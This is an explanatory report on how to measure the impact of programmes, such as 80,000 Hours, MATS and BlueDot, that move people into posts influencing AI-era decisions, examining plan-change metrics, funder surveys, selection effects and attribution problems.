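# Measuring the impact of positioning people for the AI transition

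## The theory that early work pays off through people

Several organisations train people and help them into jobs where they could influence the large decisions that governments and companies may have to make as artificial intelligence (AI) advances. Measuring the impact of this positioning means estimating how much better those decisions turn out than they would have without it. Most of the decisions haven't been made yet, so an evaluator can observe courses, career changes and jobs, but has to infer their effect on the decisions.

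In this report, a programme is any organised effort to move people into a particular kind of work, such as a course, a fellowship, career advice or headhunting. A placement occurs when a participant takes up a job or other position that the programme counts as relevant.

### The time-lag argument

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue for starting early. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should handle very capable AI. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI systems come to do most research, including research on AI itself, so that total research effort grows far faster than it could with a human workforce. Based on trends in early 2025, they estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% a year for human researchers. They expect this to compress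 a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Society would then have to make decisions in quick succession about new weapons, attempts to seize power with the help of AI, claims on resources in space and the legal status of digital minds, and many of those decisions would be hard to reverse.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some preparation for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) takes a long time however good the AI is, and their main examples concern people. Training takes years, and the knowledge and beliefs of those in charge may not adapt quickly enough once events speed up. Political terms normally last years, chief executives tend to stay about as long, and finding a successor can take months or years more. Early action can therefore change who holds power during an intelligence explosion, in ways that are hard to undo later. MacAskill and Moorhouse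 partly accept the objection that preparation is pointless because superintelligence can solve the remaining problems if it does what people want, and those problems hardly matter if it does not. They agree, for example, that searching for drug candidates by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it much better.

An evaluator should distinguish between the two mechanisms in that argument. A briefing for sitting ministers changes what they know without placing anyone in a new position, while helping a more responsible candidate win office changes who makes the decisions, even if nobody learns anything new.

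The theory partly assumes that humans will still be making decisions, since the passage on training begins with the condition that humans remain in control. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect some challenges to arrive before any AI able to manage them. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and would then control the more capable systems built later. They also expect important decisions to move at the speed of human thinking and institutional schedules, even when good AI advice is available. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. In their thought experiment of history running ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes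 to choose a response. That is too little time to learn a subject, so the decision would depend heavily on what the people in the room already knew.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill spoke of growing shares of society passing to AI decision-makers with wide discretion, while a few people inside a few companies determine the character of these systems. If that is right, the theory applies to far fewer positions, because humans still make the large decisions but only a small number of them do so. A programme could place hundreds of people in ministries and miss most of the posts that matter.

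### From one channel to the main one

MacAskill and Moorhouse think preparation can work through people, but they also want AI tools for forecasting and fact-checking, early treaties, and rules that let civil servants use the best models. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, a later list from Forethought, opens with an independent organisation to test the character of AI systems and goes on to automating strategic research, neither of which is a training scheme.

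The stronger claim, that early work pays off mainly through people, is older. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, contrasted two ways of valuing research on how society should govern AI. Under the "product model", the value lies in written answers to specific questions. Under the "field building model", it lies mostly in building the field's expertise, authority and networks, and in screening and placing junior researchers. Dafoe's rough guess was that the written product accounts for about 20% of the research's value and these other assets for the remaining 80%. Some of those assets, such as the field's reputation, don't belong to any one person in a post, so the 80% is not an estimate of what placements achieve.

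Dafoe's reason was that any detailed plan written many years ahead is almost sure to fail, but the people who tried to write it will have learnt things they can adapt. His example is the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, but the negotiations depended on details that nobody could have foreseen, including the temperaments of the people involved. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, relied on the technical skill of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost stopped it, and Bernard Baruch, who had to present it, distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that experts need breadth, readiness to adapt and trusted access to those with power. The same history also shows that able people with a good plan can still fail because of who presents it.

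Muehlhauser, in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, arrived at a similar policy from a funder's perspective. It was hard to say which intermediate goals, such as tighter regulation, would make good outcomes more likely and which would do harm. In the meantime, one thing a funder could do was find and support capable people who cared about the outcome. On this reasoning, the theory is partly a hedge by funders who do not trust their current judgement and want people with good judgement to be in place later.

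### Who acts on the theory

Four organisations supply or fund much of the activity and much of the evidence about it.

- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large philanthropic funder, and Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, name the building of "capacity", meaning talent and institutions, as one of three pillars of its AI work.
- 80,000 Hours is a career-advice organisation that offers one-to-one advising, a job board, a podcast and headhunting.
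- MATS is a research fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors.
- BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety and governance, mostly online.

Coefficient Giving funds the other three. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026). The main evaluators of these programmes are thus the people who run or fund them, who have the best access to the data but also an interest in the results.

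In 2025 80,000 Hours turned its main effort towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match skilled people at most mental work, arguing that there is a window for influence before laws and norms settle. Its case for developing talent, set out in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, is that one good hour spent on it can enable many hours of direct work. Bergal gives the simplest version of this calculation, in which someone who spends a little time drawing an equally talented friend into the field for life almost doubles their own lifetime contribution. She points out that this depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been and how easily they can persuade people of similar talent. It also assumes that the friend was not about to join anyway. The calculation counts careers, which are only indirectly connected to decisions.

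### Five links, each of which can fail

Written out in full, the theory is a chain:

1. A programme changes someone's career.
2. That person reaches a relevant post.
3. The person is still there, with usable knowledge, when the challenge comes.
4. The person influences a decision.
5. The decision is better for it.

Any of these can fail for ordinary reasons. People who want to change career may struggle to find a job. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience describe entering the field as the most complicated career transition they had undertaken. Those who do get in may arrive too late to contribute much. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, observes that recruitment typically takes years to produce results, so it is less valuable if advanced AI arrives sooner, and that organisations will increasingly be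 able to buy AI labour instead of hiring staff. Influence is also hard to judge from a job title. GovAI, the research centre that Dafoe founded, lists Dafoe as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind. The post is relevant on any definition, but an outsider cannot tell from it which of the company's decisions the appointment changed.

An example with invented numbers shows how the links combine. A programme trains 100 people and actually redirects 30% of them, or 30 people. When the challenge comes, 40% of those 30, or 12 people, are in a relevant post with knowledge they can use. Of those 12, 25%, or 3 people, have a say in a decision that matters.

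| Case (all numbers invented) | Truly redirected | In a relevant post at the time | With a say | People left of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 30% | 40% | 25% | 3 |
| Redirection halved | 15% | 40% | 25% | 1.5 |
| Posts halved | 30% | 20% | 25% | 1.5 |
| All three halved | 15% | 20% | 12.5% | about 0.4 |

Because the estimates multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. Small overestimates at every link have about the same effect. If each of the three true figures is four-fifths of its estimate, the result falls to 51% of what the programme expected. A precise estimate of one link also doesn't reduce the uncertainty about another. If the share with a say could be anything from 5% to 50%, the answer would lie between 0.6 and 6 people even if an excellent study confirmed the 30%.

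The 40% in the example applies to the people whom the programme redirected. Programmes seldom record these people separately, and instead count how many of all participants hold relevant posts. People who were already heading into the field are probably more likely to get such posts, so applying the overall rate to the redirected group would overstate the programme's effect. The calculation also leaves out the person who would otherwise have held the job.

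It also doesn't show whether the decisions improve. Muehlhauser calls doubt about whether an effect is good or bad "sign uncertainty". His simple example without it is a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, which gives an expected value of 40 units at a cost of $25,000 each. If half of that 60% were instead a chance of destroying 100 units, the expected value would drop to 10 units and the cost of each would rise to $100,000. Similarly, if two of the three people left in the table each improve a decision and the third makes one worse by as much, the programme has a net gain of one.

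### What a test has to establish

Whether someone was "truly redirected" depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme, advice or person in question. Suppose that 60 of the 100 trainees report a plan change, meaning a shift in their career plans that they attribute at least partly to the programme. If half of those 60 would have made the same move without it, the programme redirected 30 people. The other 30 are still sincere in their reports and may have good reasons to be grateful.

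Good programmes choose their participants carefully, which makes the counterfactual harder to estimate. If a fellowship admits the most able and motivated applicants, they will do well afterwards even if it teaches them nothing. A difference in outcomes that comes from whom a programme picks, rather than what it does for them, is called a selection effect. The usual remedy is to estimate the counterfactual from a comparison group of similar people who did not take part. This works only to the extent that the two groups are similar.

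Further along the chain, the problem is attribution, or deciding how much of a result to credit to a particular person or programme. Muehlhauser recounts a case in which expertise seems to have reached decision-makers just in time. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two foundations funded a task force on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report for it on control of the Soviet arsenal, and the president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped to draft, to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the resulting scheme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Nunn later said the report had an astounding effect. But in an account Muehlhauser cites, Carter and William Perry write that the two senators and their staff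 were already working on a similar plan. It is therefore unclear how much credit the report deserves, even though the participants have given their accounts and the outcome is known.

Most of the outcomes for AI are not yet known, so an evaluator who wants an answer sooner must use lead indicators, which are things they can measure now and expect to predict a later outcome. Two possible indicators are whether former trainees still work in the field after three years and whether officials ask for their advice. Each is useful only to the extent that it predicts later decisions.

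People who work on these questions hold four views about how to test the theory. Some would survey and interview participants, which is the best way to learn how a programme changed a career. Others would count placements, which shows most directly whether participants reach relevant posts and, if someone repeats the count, whether they stay. A third camp wants comparison groups, the strongest method for finding how many of the career changes would not have happened without the programme. The fourth would rely on expert judgement, which is best suited to the last step of the theory, where someone who knows the institution has to judge whether a person influenced a decision and whether the decision was better for it.

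## How 80,000 Hours counts the careers it changes

80,000 Hours has good reason to ask its users how it affected their careers, because it never meets most of them. By early 2026 it had advised more than 7,500 people one to one, while its website had reached over 10 million readers. If someone reads a few of its articles and gives up a planned medical career for AI policy, the organisation sees only some page views. An outsider might later find the policy job on that person's online profile, but wouldn't learn from it that they had planned to go into medicine or what changed their mind. The survey is also short, taking 3 to 10 minutes according to the organisation's appeal to users, *Take 80,000 Hours' annual impact survey*. There, the organisation argues that it and its donors can only learn which programmes to continue or expand by hearing users' stories.

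In January 2014, when staff worried that people might change career only after talking to someone, 80,000 Hours invited all its users to describe how it had affected their plans. Of those who reported a change, 22 people (37%) named reading online content as the only significant cause, which records of coaching sessions could not have shown.

Deciding what to count is the hard part. 80,000 Hours has revised its measure several times, mostly because it reconsidered how large a career change has to be to count, or how to allow for what would have happened anyway.

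### A 20% shift in plans

*Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, part of 80,000 Hours' 2014 annual review, defined a "significant plan change" as a shift of at least 20 percentage points in how likely someone thought they were to pursue a certain mission, cause or next step. The person had to attribute the shift to 80,000 Hours, and staff had to see a plausible story of how it happened. For example, someone who expected to go to medical school with 55% probability and law school with 45% would just qualify if they moved to 75% and 25% after reading an article. In practice, staff counted anyone who changed their best guess about what to do next.

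80,000 Hours asked in a survey, "Has engaging with 80,000 Hours caused you to significantly change your career plans?" It asked people to be "brutally honest", and 66 of the 205 who answered (32%) said yes. Staff then read each person's description of their plans before and after, usually a few sentences long, and dropped five responses from the count and added four. The fuller evaluation kept 58 cases from the survey and added 20 from a review of coaching, 19 from an earlier blog post and 10 that staff already knew about, for a total of 107 by December 2013.

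The 32% doesn't show how often readers change their plans. Staff aimed the survey at people who had changed theirs, and 80% of respondents called themselves active supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the changes were still just plans. Of 63 people staff classified, 28 had taken significant steps, such as starting a new job, 8 had taken small ones and 2 had run into difficulties. The other 25 either said it was too early to tell or left the question blank.

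80,000 Hours put the cost at about £3,500 per change, including the donations its staff could have made if they had taken better-paid jobs. It also measured the changes in years of work. If people make a major career decision every four years, and each change moves 20% of the work in that period, then 107 changes redirect about 86 years of work (107 × 4 × 0.2). The organisation had used 13 years of labour and enough money to pay for about five more. To make up for those 18 or so years, the redirected work had to become roughly 20% more valuable. This assumes that 80,000 Hours was fully responsible for every change. If half of the changes would have happened anyway, the work would have to become about 40% more valuable.

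The organisation thought it had more likely overstated than understated its influence on the 107. About a quarter of them knew its staff personally, and some may have underrated the chance that other effective altruism groups would have led them to the same career. As a check, staff wrote up ten randomly chosen cases and asked each person to correct the account. This can catch factual mistakes, but someone who is wrong about what they would otherwise have done will approve a write-up that makes the same mistake. The organisation hoped to hand more of the evaluation to outsiders and was considering a randomised trial of its coaching, which would have provided a proper comparison group.

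The 20% test lasted about a year. In *New definition of a significant plan change* (2015), 80,000 Hours explained that such a shift is hard to measure, and that the rule technically covered people who had only become surer of the career they already favoured. From then on it counted anyone who said 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. Moving from mathematics to economics within academia counted, as did giving an extra 10% of income to charity, but considering a new option and then rejecting it did not.

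The new definition also separated counting changes from valuing them. Staff would count changes each month and take people's word for the cause. They would estimate only every year or two how much good the average change did and whether other groups would have brought it about anyway, then multiply the number of changes by the average value. 80,000 Hours' *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* shows that staff still screened the answers. In that year's survey, 85 of 217 respondents reported a change. Staff counted 54 of these as new changes, after setting aside 13 people they had already recorded and 18 who did not meet the criteria, mostly because their answers were vague or they only intended to change plans later.

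### Points for impact

An average does little to help choose between programmes if some changes do far more good than others. 80,000 Hours therefore began to rate each change 0.1, 1 or 10 according to its size and expected impact, and to add up the ratings. It called the total "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) reports 3,216 changes from 2013 to November 2017, with ratings totalling 2,660.

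| Rating | Changes in 2016 | Points in 2016 | Changes in 2017 | Points in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 793 | 79 | 728 | 73 |
| 1 | 653 | 653 | 632 | 632 |
| 10 | 19 | 190 | 50 | 500 |
| Total | 1,465 | 922 | 1,410 | 1,205 |

The number of changes fell by 4%, but the points rose by 31% because staff had concentrated on the top category. During 2017 they also came to believe that some changes rated 10 deserved 100 or 1,000. With those extra categories the yearly total doubled, from roughly 1,200 to 2,400, and about 1,000 of that came from one person. The organisation's measured impact therefore fell slightly, rose by about a third or doubled, depending on how the changes were weighted.

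In notes to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours explained what the ratings stood for. Staff had originally set a rating of 1 to match one additional typical member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities. They gave 100 to someone who moved into a promising position in one of its priority careers, such as AI strategy researcher at OpenAI, in significant part because of 80,000 Hours. They very roughly equated this with a donation of $1 million to $10 million to a fund for improving the long-term future. A 10 often went to someone with about a 10% chance of reaching such a position, or to someone with a less convincing case that 80,000 Hours had made the difference.

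A single rating thus mixed the chance that the person would succeed with the chance that they would have made the change anyway. A donor who saw only a rating of 10 could not tell whether 80,000 Hours had inspired someone who was unlikely to succeed or barely influenced someone who was likely to. Staff updated the ratings, for instance lowering them if people didn't follow through. For the most valuable changes, they interviewed the person, wrote a case study and usually asked relevant organisations and donors to estimate the gain. Even so, many of the points were for impact that people might have in the future. 80,000 Hours estimated that 40% of the people who made large plan changes in 2017 had already started to have an impact, down from 72% the year before, because more of them were still in graduate school.

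80,000 Hours also asked donors directly how much credit it deserved. In 2016 it asked 20 of the largest donors among its plan changers what share of their giving they attributed to it, and 15 replied. Together they credited it with 29% of the £2.3 million they had given since 2010, and with 48% of the £12.7 million they expected to give over the next three years. 80,000 Hours thought the answers could be too high or too low, since some people say what they think the questioner wants to hear, while others dislike admitting that anyone influenced them or don't realise it.

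Even when the answers are perfectly accurate, the credit that groups claim may not add up to the benefit. In 80,000 Hours' example, Sally makes a career change worth 50 units of benefit after one group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour. She needed both, so each group can claim all 50 units, and their claims total 100. If either group's help would have been enough by itself, neither made a difference and both must claim zero. The organisation knew this was unsatisfactory but had found no better rule. The problem matters in practice for 80,000 Hours because most of its plan changers have dealt with several groups that share its aims.

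The points also distorted 80,000 Hours' planning. For 2017 it set a target of tripling the total, but it also decided to focus on large changes, which the metric underweighted and which take about two years to appear after someone first engages with the website. It dropped the target halfway through the year. According to its *Our mistakes*, staff let the standard for a 10 drift upwards in 2018, so the number they reported in that category was about 20% too low. An error of that size can hide a real trend in the organisation's growth or create a false one.

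### Two measures in place of one

80,000 Hours stopped using the points in 2019, after a researcher at its main funder followed up some of the best cases and found that 80,000 Hours had overstated its role in them. Its other reasons were that staff had applied the ratings inconsistently, many donors had not found the points useful, and the points often did little to help the organisation set priorities. It spent about one person-year building two replacements.

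One method is a detailed evaluation of "top plan changes", the small number of cases that staff expect to account for most of the value. Its unit is the DIPY, or "discounted, impact-adjusted peak year". Staff express a career change in years of work at the person's peak, adjust these for how much good the work does, and discount years further in the future. They also no longer take it at face value when someone says that 80,000 Hours changed the direction of their career. They designed a new case-study template to collect more detail on other influences and on what would have happened otherwise.

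The adjustment for impact can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Two evaluators may agree that a person will spend ten more years on AI safety because of 80,000 Hours. If one evaluator's estimate of how much good the work does is ten times the other's, their DIPY totals will differ tenfold. An evaluator who expects the work to speed up dangerous AI would enter a negative number.

The other replacement, the "criteria-based plan change", leaves out most of that judgement. A person qualifies if they have taken a different job or graduate course and there is at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. The organisation wanted a measure that staff could apply quickly, different raters would apply in the same way and donors could understand. The measure is stricter than the 2015 definition in that intentions no longer count.

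In its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours reported 188 criteria-based plan changes and 11 net new top plan changes (12 added, and one removed because it no longer met the standard). It also concluded that it had probably caused fewer plan changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget. It would have missed this if it had only counted readers. Its leading explanation was that its audience had grown very fast from 2015 to 2017, which brought in a batch of people who were unusually easy to help.

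### From 1,021 people to 19

80,000 Hours used the criteria again in its 2022 user survey, where the numbers shrink quickly from one stage to the next.

| Stage of the 2022 survey | People | Share of the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact | 1,021 | 100% |
| Met the criteria for a plan change | 266 | 26% |
| Looked moderately impressive to staff | 69 | 7% |
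| Looked most impressive to staff | 19 | 2% |

About three-quarters of the people who said their impact had risen did not meet the criteria. They may still be right, since someone can do more good in the same job or by giving to better charities. But for a theory that depends on moving people into positions, the 266 who met the criteria are the ones who matter, and their changes were spread across several problem areas, not just AI.

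The 30% threshold also means that the count of 266 criteria-based changes can overstate how many careers 80,000 Hours redirected, because a person with a 30% chance of otherwise doing something else counts as much as a person who was certain to. The expected number redirected is between about 80 (266 × 0.3), if everyone was at the threshold, and 266, if everyone would otherwise have done something else, provided that people can judge these probabilities at all.

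Staff narrowed the 266 down to 88 people in the top two groups by reading the responses and judging how much difference 80,000 Hours had made and how promising the new career looked. The other 178 were weaker on at least one of these criteria, but the totals don't show which. Respondents named the website as the main cause of their change more often than any other programme. In its notes on 2018, however, 80,000 Hours had found that almost none of its most valuable changes had happened without some personal contact with staff or the wider community. Both findings can be true if the website causes many changes and personal contact is needed for the most valuable ones. Staff are also more likely to hear about the successes of people they have met.

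None of these percentages applies to users in general, because of how the organisation found its respondents. 80,000 Hours advertised the survey in its newsletter and podcast and on social media. It also emailed everyone it had advised, people it had already recorded as plan changes, and people staff had mentioned in an internal channel for success stories. Heads of programmes wrote personally to people they had helped. This is a sensible way to find as many good cases as possible, but it doesn't show how common they are. The same applies to the 61% of respondents who named 80,000 Hours as the most influential on their careers among the effective altruism organisations, people and books in the survey. 59% of respondents also said that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and an online forum, had influenced their career plans, so many were in Sally's position.

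A coding error also hid 14 key questions from much of the audience, so 80,000 Hours had to email people again with the questions they had missed. Another error left 2011 as the default answer to when people had first come across the organisation. Staff could not tell who had meant 2011 and who had skipped the question, so they discarded that year's data.

### Six sources and no single number

A business can judge most of its activities by their effect on revenue. The former head of impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours wanted a single measure that could play the same role, and found none strong enough to rely on. The DIPY came closest, but it had serious faults:

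- Results arrived years after the advice.
- Each round of evaluation took hundreds of hours.
- Different raters often disagreed, and so did the same rater at different times.
- Staff usually put the questions to users themselves, which encourages people to give flattering answers.
- The organisation could not publish the case studies, so outsiders could not check them.
- The measure captured only a small fraction of the organisation's impact and ignored its side effects on other people.

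In preparing its review of 2021 and 2022, the organisation therefore weighed six sources against each other:

- a survey by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) of people doing work that the funder valued;
- the EA Survey, a regular survey of the effective altruism community;
- its own user survey;
- its in-depth case studies, which also produce the DIPYs;
- data on how people use its services;
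- its own and other people's impressions of the quality of what it publishes.

Combining the six sources helps because they have different weaknesses. 80,000 Hours chooses whom to invite to its own survey, but not who answers Open Philanthropy's or the EA Survey. Usage data cover nearly everyone and don't depend on memory, but they record only attention. The case studies examine very few people in depth. If all six sources supported the same conclusion, it would be much safer than if it rested on only one. However, the sources aren't fully independent, because four rely at least partly on people's own accounts of what influenced them. A common error, such as forgetting an early conversation with a friend, would affect all four.

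80,000 Hours also has no fixed rule for weighing the sources. Its former evaluation lead described considering each in light of its strengths and weaknesses, which makes the method close to expert judgement. A donor who disagrees with the verdict cannot change one weight and recalculate, as they could under the old points system.

### What the organisation publishes now

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) gave no total for plan changes under any of its definitions. It instead reported "lead metrics" for each programme and counts of jobs people found through its job board and headhunting. Its content attracted about 579,000 hours of attention in 2024, some 30% more than in 2022. Advisers held 1,317 calls in 2024, up from 284 in 2020, while users' average rating of the calls' usefulness rose only slightly, from 5.91 to 6.03 out of 7. This suggests that the advising service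 grew without users finding it less useful, but people can rate a call highly without changing careers.

The review also cited the 2024 EA Survey, in which 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important for getting them involved in effective altruism, more than mentioned any other factor. When asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, 34% mentioned it, second only to personal connections. 80,000 Hours did not recruit this sample, so these figures are better evidence of its influence than the 61% in its own survey. But they cover the effective altruism community, and most of its members don't hold posts where they could affect decisions about AI.

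For individual careers, the 2025 review cited a handful of named stories, including those of the AI safety researchers Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda. 80,000 Hours said it had kept the review short because it wasn't raising money at the time, and that the brevity made the review more positive than it would otherwise have been. Its *Organisational reviews* page states that six-monthly updates have since replaced the long reviews. Its *Half-year update* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, describes one more plan change and again gives no total. For that update, 80,000 Hours also sent a new survey to 91 organisations that might hire from its job board, so it was asking employers as well as users about its effects.

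80,000 Hours still publishes one total. In early 2026, it stated on its "about" page that over 3,000 people had told it that they had significantly changed their career plans because of it and expected to have a larger social impact. It had already recorded 3,216 such changes by November 2017, so the same statement would have been true more than eight years earlier. The total therefore doesn't show how many careers the organisation has changed since its turn towards AI.

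80,000 Hours still evaluates its impact internally. In its current strategy, it says that it does this centrally and uses the results to answer strategic questions, improve its services and check whether it is succeeding (80,000 Hours, 2026). It hired a full-time head of strategic analysis, and an internal analysis in 2025 led it to cut its advertising. Its managers may therefore know much more about its effect on careers than its published figures show.

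Other career advisers still publish a single figure. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people move into work that does more good, estimated that in 2025 it had supported more than 50 high-impact career transitions and about 70 new pledges to give to charity. It valued its counterfactual impact for the year at $2.5 million, which it presented as a 16.2-fold multiplier. Donors can easily compare that number with another charity's, but to rely on it they have to accept the value that the organisation placed on each new career and its estimate of how many people would have moved without its help.

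## Asking people in influential jobs what led them there

An evaluator can also work backwards by finding people who already do work that experts judge important and asking what shaped their careers. 80,000 Hours mostly surveyed people it was already in touch with, so respondents had an obvious reason to mention it. When the evaluator starts from jobs, no single programme chooses the sample. The evaluator can also compare programmes with each other and with influences that programmes would rarely ask about, such as a respondent's partner.

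### Two surveys by the main funder

Coefficient Giving has run two such surveys, in 2020 (as Open Philanthropy) and in 2023. Bergal describes both as in-depth surveys of people who were working on global catastrophic risks or fairly likely to do so. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at organisations working on AI research and policy, and promising people early in their careers, so not all of them held influential jobs yet.

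The surveys asked respondents to list, without prompting, the four influences that mattered most to their current career path. In 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

| Influence named in the top four, 2023 | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups (student societies) | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
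| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early author on AI risk | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

These shares overlap, because the same person could name both a university group and 80,000 Hours. The figure for MATS is probably low because the programme was still new at the time. Eli Rose, who ran the 2020 survey with Claire Zabel, estimated in Open Philanthropy's account of its methods that people often took two to four years from first hearing of effective altruism to becoming prominent enough for an invitation. Most of the effects recorded in 2020 had probably happened between 2015 and 2018. A funder who uses this method therefore learns mainly about programmes as they were several years earlier.

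Of the 242 people invited to take the 2020 survey, 217 (90%) replied, an unusually high rate, although Rose guessed that it took them about three hours. They each received $200 or could have it donated. Because so few people didn't reply, their answers could have changed the results only slightly, whereas nobody knows how many people saw 80,000 Hours' appeals and ignored them.

Rose and Zabel also tested how much the wording mattered. They first asked people to think of anything since their teens that had raised their expected positive impact above that of siblings or classmates with similar abilities, and to pick the top four. Later they showed the same people a list of 34 organisations, writings and discussion forums, and asked how much each had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second on the measures that used the list, but 13th or 15th when people had to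 think of it unaided. Rose suggested largely ignoring its high ranking, because respondents knew that Open Philanthropy would see their names and may have credited it with programmes it had funded.

Bergal's 60% comes from unprompted answers, which makes it more credible than a similar figure from a checklist. But respondents knew who was asking and could guess which influences the funder was interested in.

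The 2024 EA Survey provides a partial check from a different sample. In it, 34% of respondents credited 80,000 Hours with a large influence on their ability to do good. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 20% in Bergal's survey, because respondents picked from a list, could choose as many options as they liked, and were asked only about the previous 12 months. But 80,000 Hours came second in both surveys. The EA Survey wasn't fully independent of 80,000 Hours, however, since 18.5% of respondents reached the survey through it. When the analysts excluded those people, the share who called 80,000 Hours important for getting involved in effective altruism fell from 59% to 53%. The organization has evidently influenced this community, though somewhat less than the headline figure suggests.

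### The people who never reached the jobs

Bergal concludes from the surveys and many conversations that past programmes have had "large and predictable effects" on people now working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours cites the 60% figure when arguing that the field would have grown much less without such programmes. But whether these effects are predictable depends on what happens to all participants, and a survey of successful people leaves out most of them.

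In the two invented cases below, 100 people hold influential jobs and 25 of them once belonged to a university group.

| Invented case | Group members who reach such a job | Similar students outside the groups who do | Share of jobholders who were members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 75 of 10,000 (0.75%) | 25% |
| Large groups | 25 of 5,000 (0.5%) | 75 of 10,000 (0.75%) | 25% |

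Members are more than three times as likely as other students to reach an influential job in the first case, and less likely in the second. A survey of jobholders gives the same 25% in both. To tell the cases apart, the evaluator needs to know how many people joined a group and how many similar people did not. Even then, part of any difference could be a selection effect, since students who join an AI safety society may already be heading for the field.

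In its 2020 annual review, the Centre for Effective Altruism started with group members rather than people in influential jobs. It surveyed 145 members of groups that had received ten of its major grants in 2019. Staff judged that 86 had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism, and then rated how much of this was due to the group. They rated 64 cases weak, 19 moderate (about 13% of the members surveyed) and 3 strong (about 2%). These percentages can differ greatly from Bergal's 25% without contradicting it, because a programme can appear in many successful careers while having little effect on most of its members.

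Rose acknowledged in the introduction to the 2020 results that they were mostly data about success stories. The sample largely left out people who had started towards this work and then given up, and people whom a programme had put off entirely. Negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few of the 34 influences, but this is less reassuring because the people with most reason to complain were the least likely to be included.

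The results for individual groups have the same problem. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 44% and 53% of the credit that respondents gave to groups, depending on how the funder weighted the answers. These groups may be excellent, but they also recruit from universities whose students are unusually likely to get influential jobs anyway, and 61% of the 2020 respondents had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities. Rose also noted that a fair number of respondents had founded or organised the group they credited. Many of them must have been interested already, though running the group may have deepened their commitment.

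### A sample chosen by the funder

Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the programmes, chose the sample for the 2020 survey, so no single programme selected it. It asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to nominate people with especially valuable careers. As a rough standard, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent the person from being shut out of the field. Some advisers worked for organisations on the survey's list, and leaders of several listed organisations, including 80,000 Hours, commented on the questions.

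Another criterion affects the result more directly. Rose and Zabel looked for people who knew enough about effective altruism, or were close enough to someone in the community, not to find such detailed questions strange. This was a practical way to get long, candid answers, but it made the sample much more likely to include people whom effective altruism programmes had influenced, and it largely excluded senior officials and company executives who had never come across the movement.

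Bergal describes the 2023 survey as similar. If it selected people in the same way, the 60% applies to a network that the funder already knew, and the figure for everyone with influence over AI is probably lower. If this network fills half of the influential posts, and these programmes helped nobody outside it, the share across all such posts would be 30%. If the network fills a tenth, the share would be 6%.

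The funder's judgement also affected some of the 2020 rankings. Advisers gave each respondent a weight to represent the expected value of their career, so that influences on the most promising people would count for more. OpenAI scored much better with these weights than without them, because its employees tended to receive high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact. Someone who thinks working at OpenAI does harm would reverse that part of the result.

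### Important without being necessary

A person might name a programme as one of their four main influences even if they would have reached the same job without it. One of the grantmakers Bergal quotes in support of her case describes a Coefficient Giving grant and a GovAI fellowship as very important to their career, but adds that they "probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless", though much more slowly. If the two programmes brought this person into the field three years earlier, together they deserve credit for those three years of work and for whatever the head start made possible later, but not for the whole career.

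The 2020 survey included questions about whether another event would have had a similar effect. But the main published rankings are based on how often people named an influence or how helpful they found it, without subtracting what would have happened otherwise. To subtract that, people would have to judge what would have happened to them without the influence, which they may do badly.

Answers to the open question also showed that careers have many other causes. The 217 respondents in 2020 listed 867 top factors, about four each. Rose classified only 45–50% of these as clearly connected with effective altruism or related communities. Most of the rest were things like a supportive family or an altruistic temperament, which no funder can take credit for. Programmes may still have made a difference by giving people who already had these advantages something specific to do.

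### Two programmes, one career

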